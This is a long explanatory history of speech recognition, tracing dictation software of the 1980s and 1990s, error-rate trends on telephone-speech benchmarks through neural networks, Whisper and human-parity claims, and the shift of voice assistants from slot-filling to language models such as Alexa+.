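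Dictation software often adapts to a user's voice by taking a weighted average. Suppose that the built-in model puts a vowel's main resonance at 500 hertz and that the developers give this figure the weight of 20 examples. A user then says the vowel five times, averaging 600 hertz. The new estimate is (20 × 500 + 5 × 600) ÷ 25, or 520 hertz. After 80 examples with the same average, it reaches 580 hertz. The first few examples change the estimate only slightly, so a cough or a slip of the tongue does little damage.

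Adapting to a user's vocabulary was harder, because no dictionary contains every name. Tangora users could add a word by spelling it and saying it once. By the late 1990s, according to Reddy's retrospective, vocabularies were so large that users no longer knew which rare words were missing. They saw every unrecognised name as a mistake, so the software had to learn new words from one or two examples. This still required some work from the user. *Continuous Speech Recognition for Clinicians* (Zafar, Overhage and McDonald, 1999) found that efficient recognition depended on starting with a dictionary of all the words a doctor expected to use, with their pronunciations.

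### Keeping up with the speaker

A recogniser can usually become more accurate by examining more possibilities, but the extra processing makes the text fall behind the speaker. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) describes a continuous-speech program that the Bakers wrote at IBM in the 1970s. It had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence.

By 1990 Dragon had nearly closed this gap on a personal computer. Bamberg, Chow and colleagues, in *The Dragon Continuous Speech Recognition System*, tested a recogniser on breast X-ray reports with a vocabulary of 842 words. At first it needed nearly three minutes to decode three seconds of speech, about 60 times slower than real time. The largest speedup, a factor of ten, came from a rough preliminary comparison that picked out, at each moment, about 48 words that might be starting. Only those words went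 on to the full comparison, which used hidden Markov models. Tidying the code doubled the speed, and rewriting a few routines in the processor's own instructions gave another factor of 1.5. Better hardware at least doubled the speed again, bringing the combined speedup to about 60 times.

The preliminary comparison could discard the right word, but the team reported little loss of accuracy. The recogniser got 3.4% of words wrong, though only one person had tested it. Dragon's program also ran faster on newer computers without changes. It took 2.8 seconds to process each second of speech on a PC with Intel's 386 processor and 1.5 seconds on one with its successor, the 486.

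James Baker, who co-wrote Reddy's retrospective, attributes Dragon's later success to this kind of work. By his account, the company simplified existing algorithms to get the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, rather than inventing radically new ones that made fewer errors. Baker is not a neutral source, but the 1990 figures support his account, since all those improvements saved time and none reduced errors.

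### NaturallySpeaking and ViaVoice

General-purpose dictation software became much cheaper before 1997, but until then it still required users to pause between words. DragonDictate cost $9,000 in 1990. According to Speech Technology Magazine's *Speech's Price War*, competition cut the price of such systems to about $1,000 within a few years, and later to under $100 for starter versions. By then, faster processors had made special circuit boards unnecessary. Sales rose, but not dramatically.

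Even though radiologists routinely dictate reports, most refused to pause between words. An IBM manager told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists had decided to wait for software that recognized continuous speech (*Speech recognition companies hope radiologists embrace new products*). IBM then built MedSpeak, a product for dictating radiology reports in continuous speech (Lai and Vergo, 1997, *MedSpeak*). It had a vocabulary of 25,000 words and cost $12,500 to $15,000, including the computer, according to Tech Monitor.

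In late 1993 the Bakers worked out from the growth in computer speed and memory that the best desktop machines would handle continuous dictation within a few years. They sold a quarter of Dragon to the disk-drive maker Seagate to pay for development. The result, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, went on sale in June 1997 for about $700. IBM had heard it was coming and rushed out ViaVoice in August for $99. Dragon cut its price to $299, then $199, and by September 1998 shops were selling NaturallySpeaking for $99.95. An industry analyst who used both programs found them about equally accurate.

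| System | Year | Price | Vocabulary | Pauses | Voice training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangora | 1987 | research system | 20,000 words | yes | 20 minutes | PC AT with four signal-processing units |
| DragonDictate | 1990 | $9,000 | 30,000 words | yes, a quarter of a second | none before use | 386 PC with 8 MB of memory and a special board |
| NaturallySpeaking | 1997 | $695 | 23,000 or 30,000 words | no | 18 minutes to an hour | 133 MHz Pentium PC with 32 MB of memory and a sound card |
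| Built-in dictation | 2026 | included with the device | practically unlimited | no | none | ordinary phone or computer |

Sources differ on NaturallySpeaking's vocabulary size and training time. Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* gives 30,000 words and 18 minutes of training, plus 20 minutes while the computer processed the recording. IEEE's slides give 23,000 words and 45 minutes. Reviewers for Speech Technology Magazine's *The Verdict is in for Continuous Speech* spent about an hour on training. NaturallySpeaking had brought back the reading session that DragonDictate had dropped, but this restriction soon eased too. In 1998, IBM announced a version of ViaVoice that needed only two sentences of training.

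### Whether 1997 was a jump

Janet Baker called NaturallySpeaking "a critical breakthrough" in the Speech Technology Magazine article *Dragon Slays Robot*. It probably was for users, because they could talk normally to an ordinary computer about any subject. Reviewers who had tested such software for more than five years compared the new programs to the Holy Grail.

Dictation speed had been rising for years. An experienced user could dictate more than 40 words a minute to DragonDictate. A later Tangora prototype reached 50 to 70, according to Tech Monitor, and IBM claimed up to 100 for VoiceType, which still required pauses between words. IEEE's slides also give 100 words a minute for NaturallySpeaking, while IBM claimed 140 for ViaVoice. If these figures are right, people who had already learned to pause gained comfort from NaturallySpeaking but little speed. The pauses had also been shrinking.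 Speech Technology Magazine's *Speech's Holy Grail* reported after a conference in October 1996 that they were beginning to disappear in some systems.

In late 1995, commentators expected continuous dictation on desktop computers in 2000 at the earliest, so NaturallySpeaking arrived at least three years sooner than they expected. That is short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump, and it is measured against opinions rather than a trend. The Bakers extrapolated the trend in computing power, and the product arrived about when they expected. IBM released ViaVoice soon afterward, which is also evidence against a large jump in technique, because even a rushed project could not have produced it so quickly unless IBM already had most of the technology. The best explanation is that computers improved steadily, and dictation software suddenly became much more useful once they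 were fast enough for continuous speech.

In 1976, Raj Reddy had made a longer-term forecast that a connected-speech system could be built for $20,000 within ten years. It took longer than that, according to the retrospective. How much longer depends on the vocabulary, which the retrospective's version of the forecast doesn't specify. The Japanese company NEC was selling a connected-word recogniser by 1979, according to Moore, but its vocabulary was at most 120 words. In 1986, Reddy's deadline, Tangora had a vocabulary of 5,000 words but still needed pauses. Dragon's prototype for X-ray reports came four years after the deadline, and NaturallySpeaking came 11 years after it. By then the reviewers thought that a suitable computer and the software could cost as little as $1,200 to $1,800 together, less than a tenth of Reddy's price even before adjusting for inflation.

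### From boxed software to phones

By the end of 1997, Dragon had sold 29,463 copies of NaturallySpeaking and IBM had sold 46,182 of ViaVoice, modest sales for software that was supposed to be revolutionary. A few years later, Computerworld New Zealand's *Dragon dictates its last message* described the market as flat and consumers as uninterested. The need to correct mistakes may have been part of the reason. Moore cites a 2004 study in a rehabilitation journal which suggested that a typical user entered about 16 words a minute, far below the advertised speeds. Janet Baker had pointed out that a program with 95% accuracy makes almost twice as many mistakes as one with 97%, and that people notice the difference. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) reported that accuracy had risen from about 75% in the first NaturallySpeaking to 95% ten years later, while training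 time had fallen from 45 minutes to a few.

Dictation became common once it came free with phones. Reddy's 2014 retrospective explains that phones sent the user's speech to remote servers, which returned the text within a few hundred milliseconds. The servers could draw on recordings from millions of people, so nobody had to read out a script. But they could not easily adapt to one person's voice and surroundings, and the retrospective estimated that such adaptation could halve the error rate.

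IBM had tried a similar arrangement in 1987. A PC on the user's desk could compress speech from 30,000 bytes a second to 100, few enough to send over an ordinary telephone line to a Tangora machine elsewhere. Several offices could share that machine, but only one person could dictate at a time.

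## What error rates show about speech recognition from 1988 to 2026

Scores on shared tests are a better guide to progress in speech recognition than the history of dictation software, which improved largely because computers got faster. From 1987 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied test recordings and scoring rules to government-funded speech laboratories, and researchers kept using some of these recordings for decades. On telephone conversations, the best error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 5.1% in 2017, an average relative fall of about 9% a year. Much of the fall came after 2011, when neural networks began to replace one part of the standard recogniser. Whether that was a jump depends on which earlier years one uses to calculate the trend.

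### From read sentences to telephone calls

The first shared tests used read speech. Volunteers read out database requests, which Sphinx became known for recognising, and, from about 1992, articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and other business news. Recognisers improved quickly on this material, and Young writes that by the mid-1990s they could transcribe unrestricted dictation with reasonable accuracy. But speech read aloud into a good microphone has no hesitations, changes of mind or background music.

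Radio has all of these complications. In a 1995 trial on *Marketplace*, a public-radio business programme, the best system got 27% of the words wrong. In 1998, the best system got 13.5% wrong on a broader selection of radio and television news, but it needed roughly 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of sound. The best system limited to ten hours of computing per hour of sound got 16.1% wrong.

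Conversation was even harder to recognize. Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. A 1995 paper quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) put earlier error rates on it at around 70%. According to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, the best system in the April 1995 evaluation had an error rate of 43% when it adapted to each speaker and 50% when it didn't. By autumn 1997 the lowest error rate was 35.1% on a second set of Switchboard calls, but still 53.7% on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

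The official results of the March 2000 test (NIST, 2000) include a rare direct comparison between years. Dragon entered the recogniser it had used in 1998, which got 30.0% of the words wrong across Switchboard and CallHome. The new systems from AT&T and BBN got about 29% wrong, and SRI's got 30.2% wrong, so two more years of work had brought most laboratories little improvement. Cambridge University's system did much better, with 25.4% wrong.

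Programme managers moved researchers on to harder recordings whenever error rates had fallen substantially. Once errors are rare, a test can no longer distinguish a good system from a slightly better one. A recogniser with a 2% error rate makes 100 mistakes in a 5,000-word test, and chance could easily change that by ten or more. Even in the 1998 news test, the differences between the three leading systems weren't statistically significant. Recordings of newspapers read aloud were also very different from the broadcasts and calls that people wanted to transcribe. As with the database tests, error rates were higher on the harder material, rising from Sphinx's 4% on read requests to 43% on Switchboard.

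NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the official tests that followed. They included telephone conversations from 2002 until autumn 2004 but covered only meetings from 2005, so the official record for telephone speech stops seven years before neural networks arrived.

### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

Until about 2010 most leading recognisers used hidden Markov models with a mixture of bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) for each state. Researchers had tried replacing the mixtures with neural networks in the early 1990s, but had limited success. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives using weights that the program adjusts during training. The early networks had only one or two layers between input and output. A Language Log reader recalled almost being laughed out of the room at a 1996 job interview for telling BBN's engineers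 that neural networks were worth studying.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) describes a version built at Microsoft with seven such layers of 2,048 units each, which the team had first reported in 2011. To build it, the team first trained an older type of recogniser, which used Gaussian mixtures, and had it label every ten-millisecond slice of the training recordings with one of 9,304 states. These were the triphone states of earlier systems, with similar ones merged. The team then trained the network to predict each slice's label from that slice and the five slices on each side. Gaussian mixtures had trouble using so many neighbouring slices at once.

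The network's output isn't quite what a hidden Markov model needs. It gives the probability of a state given the sound, and the model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(state)

The program can again ignore P(sound) and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives 60% to a state of "a" that accounts for 6% of all slices, and 30% to a state of "t" that accounts for 1%. The scores are 60 ÷ 6 = 10 and 30 ÷ 1 = 30, so the sound fits "t" better, even though "a" is more probable overall. The program then searches the hidden Markov model for the best path as before, with the same dictionary and language model.

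The team compared the network with Gaussian mixtures trained on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls, and with its own best older system, which had about 2,000 hours of training data, adapted to each speaker and went over the recordings several times:

| Test recordings | Mixtures, 309 hours | Network, 309 hours | Best older system, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls, 2000 test | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
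| Switchboard calls, 2003 test | 37.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% |
| Fisher calls, 2003 test | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | not reported |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | not reported |

With equal data, the network made between a quarter and a third fewer errors than an older system. It was slightly better than the best older system on one test, equal on another and worse on a third. The technique was a large advance, but the first system to use it barely improved on the best earlier results. It reached about the same accuracy with less than a sixth of the data and a much simpler procedure.

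Further experiments on the 2000 Switchboard calls showed where the gain came from. A network with a single hidden layer, given only one slice at a time, had an error rate of 26.0%, worse than the mixtures. Adding the neighbouring slices reduced it to 22.4%. Spreading roughly the same number of weights over seven layers reduced it to 17.1%, and relabelling the training data and removing unneeded weights took off the last percentage point. Yu, Seide and Li credit affordable graphics processors and a new way of setting the initial weights with making such deep networks trainable.

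The relative gain varied widely by task. Google's error rate fell from 16.0% to 12.3% on spoken searches and messages, and from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos. IBM's error rate on broadcast news fell from 18.8% to 17.5%. All these systems kept the hidden Markov model. Reddy's retrospective calls this a great advantage of the hybrid, because decades of earlier techniques still worked with it.

### How many years the jump was worth

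To convert the one-third reduction into years, one has to know how fast errors were falling before. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, supply most of the landmarks:

| Year | Switchboard error rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | best hidden Markov model recogniser |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM, the winner of that year's evaluation |
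| 2011 | 16.1% | Microsoft's first large neural network |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM, combining several kinds of network |

If errors fall by a constant percentage each year, the jump from 23.6% to 16.1% is worth ln(16.1 ÷ 23.6) ÷ ln(1 − annual fall). Counting in whole years, the first three landmarks allow three different trends:

| Trend taken from | Annual fall in errors | Value of the 2011 jump |
|---|---|---|
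| 1995 to 2000 | 14.8% | 2.4 years |
| 1995 to 2004 | 10.9% | 3.3 years |
| 2000 to 2004 | 5.8% | 6.4 years |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. They would reach it only if errors had been falling by less than about 3.8% a year.

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner wrote in a blog post that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001", as Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* reported. If Fortner was right, the old trend would never have reached the network's score, and the jump relative to that trend would be infinitely large. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the post poorly informed and compared it to pronouncing aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. That is a fair reply to the claim that the field was dead, but it doesn't address whether accuracy had stopped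 improving.

Between 2000 and 2004 the best error rate fell by a fifth. This probably understates the progress, because the 2004 recordings seem to have been harder: a later IBM recogniser had an error rate of 5.5% on the Switchboard calls from 2000 and about 8% on the 2004 test. If the recordings had been equally hard, the trend before 2004 would be steeper and the jump smaller than 6.4 years. The evidence for 2005 to 2010 is much thinner. Progress may well have slowed, but NIST had also stopped testing telephone speech, so a flat line on a chart could partly reflect missing tests.

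All of these figures compare the network with a weaker system trained on the same data. AI Impacts' definition compares each new record with the previous one, and by that standard there was no jump in 2011. The trend from 1995 to 2004 would have reached the network's 16.1% error rate in about 2003, some eight years before the network did. IBM's 8.0% in 2015 also came later than that trend implied, but at roughly the time implied by the slower trend from 2000 to 2004.

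The later scores fit an acceleration better, though this too depends on the starting point. The error rate fell by about 17% a year from Microsoft's 16.1% in 2011 to its 5.1% in 2017, faster than in any of the earlier periods. Measured from IBM's 15.2% in 2004, it fell by only 8% a year. Neural networks may just have restored the earlier pace after several slow years.

Users of a particular product could still see a sudden improvement. According to Moore's timeline of the field, Google announced in July 2015 that a new kind of network had cut transcription errors by 49% in its telephone services. If errors had otherwise been falling by 10.9% a year, that one update equaled almost six years of progress.

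### Predicting letters directly

The hybrid recogniser still needed a pronunciation dictionary, thousands of triphone states and an older recogniser to label its training data. End-to-end recognisers learn to turn sound into text without these. *Deep Speech* (2014), from the Chinese company Baidu, was an early example tested on Switchboard. For every slice of sound, its network assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank, meaning "no new letter here".

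The training data contain the sentence but not the moment at which each letter begins, so the program has to consider every possible timing. It merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, written here as "–". If the word is again "at" and the recording is three slices long, five sequences produce it: aat, att, a–t, –at and at–. The program adds up their probabilities, and training adjusts the network to raise the total. The blank also makes double letters possible, since "t–t" becomes "tt" while "tt" becomes a single "t".

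A recogniser that starts with no knowledge of pronunciation has to learn more from its training data. With 300 hours of data, Deep Speech got 25.9% of the words wrong on the full test from 2000, which includes both Switchboard and CallHome, compared with 25.8% for an earlier recogniser that used Gaussian mixtures. With about 2,000 more hours, Deep Speech's error rate fell to 16.0%. It still wasn't fully end-to-end, because it used a separate n-gram language model to choose between possible sentences.

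For some years the hybrids remained more accurate. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) raised the question of whether developers still needed expertise in speech or could simply train a neural network on recordings and transcripts. IBM's researchers wanted the lowest possible error rate on Switchboard, even if the system was slower or more complex, so they kept the hidden Markov model and achieved 6.6%.

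### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. Baidu had made a similar claim the year before about read English, which is easier to recognise. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) explains how Microsoft measured human performance. A commercial firm already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, and one week the researchers included the 2000 test without comment. One person transcribed each fragment and another checked it. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and Microsoft's recogniser did slightly better on both.

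Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted the 5.9% figure because an older estimate for this kind of speech was 4%. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had the transcription company Appen repeat the measurement with selected staff. Three people each transcribed the recordings, listening three or four times and spending 12 to 14 minutes per minute of speech. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work.

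| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers after checking, 2017 | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

By IBM's standard, machines were close to people on Switchboard and far behind on CallHome. The disagreement about CallHome probably came mostly from omissions, since IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's had. Neither measurement is wrong, because Microsoft measured the accuracy a client gets from a routine order, while IBM measured what good transcribers can do when they take their time.

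More seriously, IBM's team objected that 36 of the 40 people in the Switchboard test recordings also appear in the standard training data, some of them in as many as eight other calls. A network can memorise how these people talk, so the test partly measures speaker-dependent recognition, which is what Harpy did in 1976. Across six test sets, IBM's recogniser had an average error rate of about 8%, which the team considered more realistic than the 5.5% on Switchboard.

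In August 2017 Microsoft announced a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. By then the differences were smaller than the test could reliably measure. The only reference transcripts for conversational speech are ones people have made, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, and those people make mistakes too. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study in which 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were "judgment calls" about contractions, hesitations or speech too fast to make out.

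Transcripts with the same number of errors can also differ in quality. A reader of Language Log objected that people's mistakes usually preserve the gist, while a machine's can be bizarre. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found the errors largely alike, and both people and the recogniser had trouble with short function words. The main exception was that the recogniser confused "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. This confusion hardly matters in a meeting transcript, but an assistant that mistakes hesitation for agreement could book the wrong flight.

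The announcement surprised specialists. In 2015 IBM's researchers had extrapolated the trend and expected systems to reach human accuracy within a decade. In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said this was up to three years away, and in October he wrote that reaching it that year had been unexpected. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum admitted that in the 1980s he had thought the problem was 40 or 50 years from being solved.

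But the error rate fell at close to its usual pace in 2016. It went from IBM's 6.6% in April to Microsoft's 5.8% in October, a 12% fall in six months. At the pace of 2011 to 2017, that would have taken about eight months. IBM reached 5.5% through a series of small gains. A single network with four layers scored 8.0%. Adding two layers cut the rate to 7.7%, adding a second way of representing the sound cut it to 7.2%, and combining three networks cut it to 6.7%. Better language models, most of them neural, accounted for the rest.

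After that, Switchboard was of little use for measuring further progress. By about 2022 the best published error rate had fallen only to 4.3%, and the researchers acknowledged that most of the test speakers were also in their training data.

### Whisper and the recordings that remain difficult

IBM had found that recognisers did much better on speech resembling their training data. OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, addressed this weakness. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts, more than 300 times as much as IBM had used for Switchboard. A single network converts up to 30 seconds of sound into punctuated text, without a pronunciation dictionary, hidden states or a separate language model.

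OpenAI tested Whisper on collections that it had not used for training. The second version of the large model got 13.8% of the words wrong on Switchboard, more than twice Microsoft's rate five years earlier. But Microsoft's recogniser, unlike Whisper, had learned from Switchboard calls and their transcribing conventions. A fairer comparison is with Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of the words wrong on audiobooks, so those scores alone don't show Whisper's advance. On Switchboard, wav2vec 2.0 got 28.3% wrong, and across a range of other English recordings Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average.

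Whisper's accuracy was still uneven. Its error rate was 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. For other languages, the error rate depended heavily on how much transcribed speech OpenAI had found. It roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in training data, so a language with 10 hours of recordings would have five or six times the error rate of one with 10,000. The size of the gap for accented speech is uncertain because human transcribers may also find such speech harder, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* notes.

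Developers have since extended speech recognition to many more languages. Meta reported in November 2025 that its Omnilingual ASR system covered more than 1,600 languages, with a character error rate below 10% in 78% of them. This is a looser standard than a word error rate below 10%, because one wrong character can make a whole word wrong.

Noise and distance from the microphone remain a problem even in English. In Jurafsky and Martin's figures, the error rate at dinner parties is 18 times the rate on audiobooks. That gap is larger than the improvement on Switchboard, where 22 years of work reduced the error rate by a factor of about eight.

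## Voice assistants, from air-travel queries to Siri AI

After transcribing a request such as "wake me at ten", a voice assistant has to work out which action the user wants, collect the details and pass them to a program that can carry it out. Researchers refined this method on questions about air travel in the 1990s, and Siri brought it to the public in 2011. Since 2025, Amazon and Apple have replaced much of this method with large language models, which can handle far more wordings. However, Amazon's new assistant has sometimes been worse than the old one at turning on lights.

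### A flight request with a missing city

*Speech-language Pre-training for End-to-end Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) gives a typical request: "What flights are available from Pittsburgh to Baltimore on Thursday morning". The intent is flight information, and the slots are the two cities, the date and the time of day. If the user forgets to mention Pittsburgh, the slot for the departure city is empty.

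A trained model first chooses the intent and labels each word. It labels "Baltimore" as a destination and "Thursday" as a date, and marks "what" and "are" as belonging to no slot. In names of several words, the labels also distinguish the first word from the rest. In an example from *Leveraging Sentence-level Information with Encoder LSTM for Semantic Slot Filling* (2016), the label for "New" marks the beginning of a destination and the label for "York" marks its continuation, so the program doesn't take them for two cities.

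The departure city is still empty, and a flight search can't run without one, so the assistant asks for it. The user replies "Pittsburgh". On its own this could be a destination or the start of a question about the weather, but the program has recorded what it asked and puts the word in the empty slot. Then the user says "Actually, make it Friday". The program recognises a correction, replaces the date and leaves the other slots alone:

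| Slot | After the first request | After "Pittsburgh" | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | empty | Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh |
| Destination | Baltimore | Baltimore | Baltimore |
| Date | Thursday | Thursday | Friday |
| Time | morning | morning | morning |

The assistant can now convert the cities to airport codes and Friday to a calendar date, and call the airline's search service:

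```
find_flights(from="PIT", to="BWI", date="2026-12-11", before="12:00")
```

The service needs no English. It returns a list of flights, which the assistant turns into a spoken reply.

Corrections are harder to interpret when a word fits more than one slot. If the user had said "Actually, Philadelphia", the assistant would have had to guess or ask which city to replace.

### The air-travel tests

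The Pittsburgh request comes from the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), a collection of recorded questions begun in 1990 under the US defence agency that had funded Harpy. In *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington called their pilot the first full-scale attempt to collect test data for systems that both recognise and interpret speech. They noted that natural-language researchers had typically worked without such data. Tennant had made much the same complaint ten years earlier.

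The organisers wanted to record spontaneous speech, which is hard to do before a machine exists that can answer it. *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding* describes how they gave each participant a travel problem to solve by talking to a computer, while a hidden person produced the answers. The flight data came from the Official Airline Guide and covered ten American cities.

The task was therefore narrow. The version that later researchers commonly used has 4,978 training sentences, 893 test sentences and a vocabulary of only 572 words. According to *Don't Parse, Generate! A Sequence to Sequence Architecture for Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing* (2020), about 70% of the requests have the same intent, which is to ask about flights.

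Slots are a harder test, and researchers score them with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the program's slots that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct slots that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a sentence has three slots and the program finds two of them without adding any wrong ones, its precision is 100%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 80%.

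At first, researchers usually built separate models for the intent and the slots. *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network Models for Joint Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2016) used one small neural network for both, which makes sense because a request that names two cities is probably about flights. By 2021 the best systems identified more than 99% of the intents and had an F1 above 98% for slots, according to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021). The survey also describes a 2018 analysis in which Béchet and Raymond estimated that about 2.5% of the sentences had wrong slot labels and concluded that ATIS was no longer useful. At that rate, about 22 of the test sentences would have wrong reference answers, a problem the database tests also had.

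*Don't Parse, Generate!* defends ATIS, a dataset of air-travel queries, as a research tool because the dataset contains many categories and word sequences that programs have not encountered before. But even a perfect score on ATIS would be poor evidence of how well an assistant can answer questions on any subject.

### Telephone menus, CALO and Siri

Companies that answered calls by machine used a more cautious version of slot-filling, in which a spoken menu asks for one detail at a time. After "Which city are you leaving from?", the recogniser only has to choose among city names, and the question determines which slot the answer fills. This prevents many errors but makes calls longer, because the caller has to answer four questions to make a request that would fit in one sentence. Few people enjoyed these menus, and according to a 2005 book quoted in Moore (2016), *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*,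 voice interfaces had become "notorious for fostering frustration and failure".

Siri grew out of CALO, a much more ambitious project to build an office assistant that would learn from its user how to organise meetings, email and documents. The US defence agency began paying SRI International, a research institute in California, to lead the project in 2003. SRI later set up a separate company, Siri, to make a consumer product. The company released an iPhone app in 2010. Apple bought the company that year and built Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

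Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) lists requests from a 2010 demonstration of Siri. One was to book a table for two at Il Fornaio in San Jose for 7:30 the next evening. This has the same structure as an ATIS request, with one intent (booking a table) and slots for the restaurant, city, number of people, date and time. But Siri also handled films, local events and directions, and after 2011 it came with a phone that millions of people would have bought without it.

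Moore calls Siri's release in 2011 a step change in how the public saw speech technology, because it was the first time many ordinary users could ask their phones questions or give them commands by voice. Dictation software had remained a niche product. The sudden change was mostly in who had access to the technique. Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana soon followed Siri.

### How many people used assistants

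Moore cites a survey of users around the world in which 13% used something like Siri every day, while 46% had tried it once and given up, mainly because of inaccuracy and a lack of privacy. The survey comes from a 2015 master's thesis at Moore's own university, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but they fit Moore's observation that most YouTube videos of assistants showed people using them for laughs. Moore attributes the low use to a habitability gap, in which an interface becomes so flexible that users no longer know what they can say to it.

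Later figures show that people bought many devices. Schmid's *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (2026) gives a total of more than 600 million for Amazon's assistant alone. In India, smart speaker sales grew by 86% in 2025, according to Mint's *Smart speakers are stuck in limbo* (2026). These figures count devices whether or not anyone uses them, so they can't show whether the 13% has risen.

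People's use of the devices seems to have changed little. According to Mint, for the first ten years people used them mostly for reminders, timers, weather and music. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, admits to using the old Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, and says its failures were training in not relying on it for anything else. Users of PLANES reacted the same way in the late 1970s, when they stopped asking questions that the program could have answered.

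### Alexa's lists of phrases

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 on the Echo, a home speaker. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, acknowledged in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on his blog All Things Distributed, that Alexa was not the first product with voice recognition. He thought the important difference was that outside developers could give it new abilities, which Amazon calls skills.

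To build a skill, a developer had to anticipate what users would say and list many phrases for each intent. A pizzeria might need "order a large pizza", "get me a large pizza" and dozens of others. Users had to remember to say "Alexa, ask", then the name of the skill, then the request. Vogels compares this to the typed command lines of the 1970s. Amazon later let people leave out the skill's name and hold longer exchanges, but the software still sorted every request into one of a fixed set of intents.

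Alexa now has more than 100,000 skills, according to Schmid. Their total coverage is enormous, but it consists of thousands of small grammars written by different people. Users can't see the limits of each one, just as buyers of database front ends couldn't in the 1980s.

### Language models in place of fixed intents

A large language model makes the lists of phrases unnecessary. The developer describes what a service does and which details it needs, and the model writes the call. Vogels gives the example of the request "I need some rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17". Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, turns this into a structured search of a shop, although nobody listed that sentence in advance. The name of the call still serves as an intent and its parameters as slots, but the model can choose among far more calls and fill in their parameters from far more wordings.

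Alexa+ can also combine services. In Amazon's example, a user asks it to book a table for lunch and tell a friend about it. The software calls a restaurant service, then puts the reservation details in a text message. Alexa's original design treated each request as one intent, so a developer would have had to write a special intent for this combination.

In Alexa+, Amazon groups services, software and instructions into what it calls "experts", each for a certain kind of task. A routing system sends each request to the language model that suits it best and tries to balance accuracy against speed. The models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. If a company offers no interface for other programs, Alexa+ can navigate the company's website as a person would.

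Amazon acknowledged from the start that language models often give different answers to the same question, which may not matter in a chat but does when the software controls devices in someone's home. The company said it had built new systems to base the answers on reliable information.

### Why a light switch became less reliable

The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025) reports that Alexa+ could understand "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" and adjust both the lights and the heating, but was less consistent than the old Alexa with lights, timers and music. After an upgrade to Alexa+, a voice-controlled Bosch coffee machine stopped making coffee reliably, and the assistant gave a different explanation almost every time.

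Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, explained the difference to The Verge. The old assistants were "template matchers" that detected a keyword such as "play" and then looked for one to three more words, such as the name of a radio station. Ordinary code did the rest, the same way every time. A language model has to interpret the whole request and then write a call in the exact form the device requires. It can get either step wrong, and because it normally chooses its output partly at random, a request that worked yesterday may fail today.

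Even a small loss of reliability is noticeable at home. Suppose a family gives 20 commands a day. If the old assistant fails at 0.5% of them and the new one fails at 3%, failures go from once every ten days to about four times a week. These rates are invented, but they show how an assistant that gets 97% of commands right could seem broken to people used to 99.5%.

Developers can remove the randomness, but Riedl pointed out that this would make an assistant duller in conversation and worse at telling bedtime stories. It wouldn't necessarily make the assistant more accurate, since a model that misinterprets a command would misinterpret it the same way each time.

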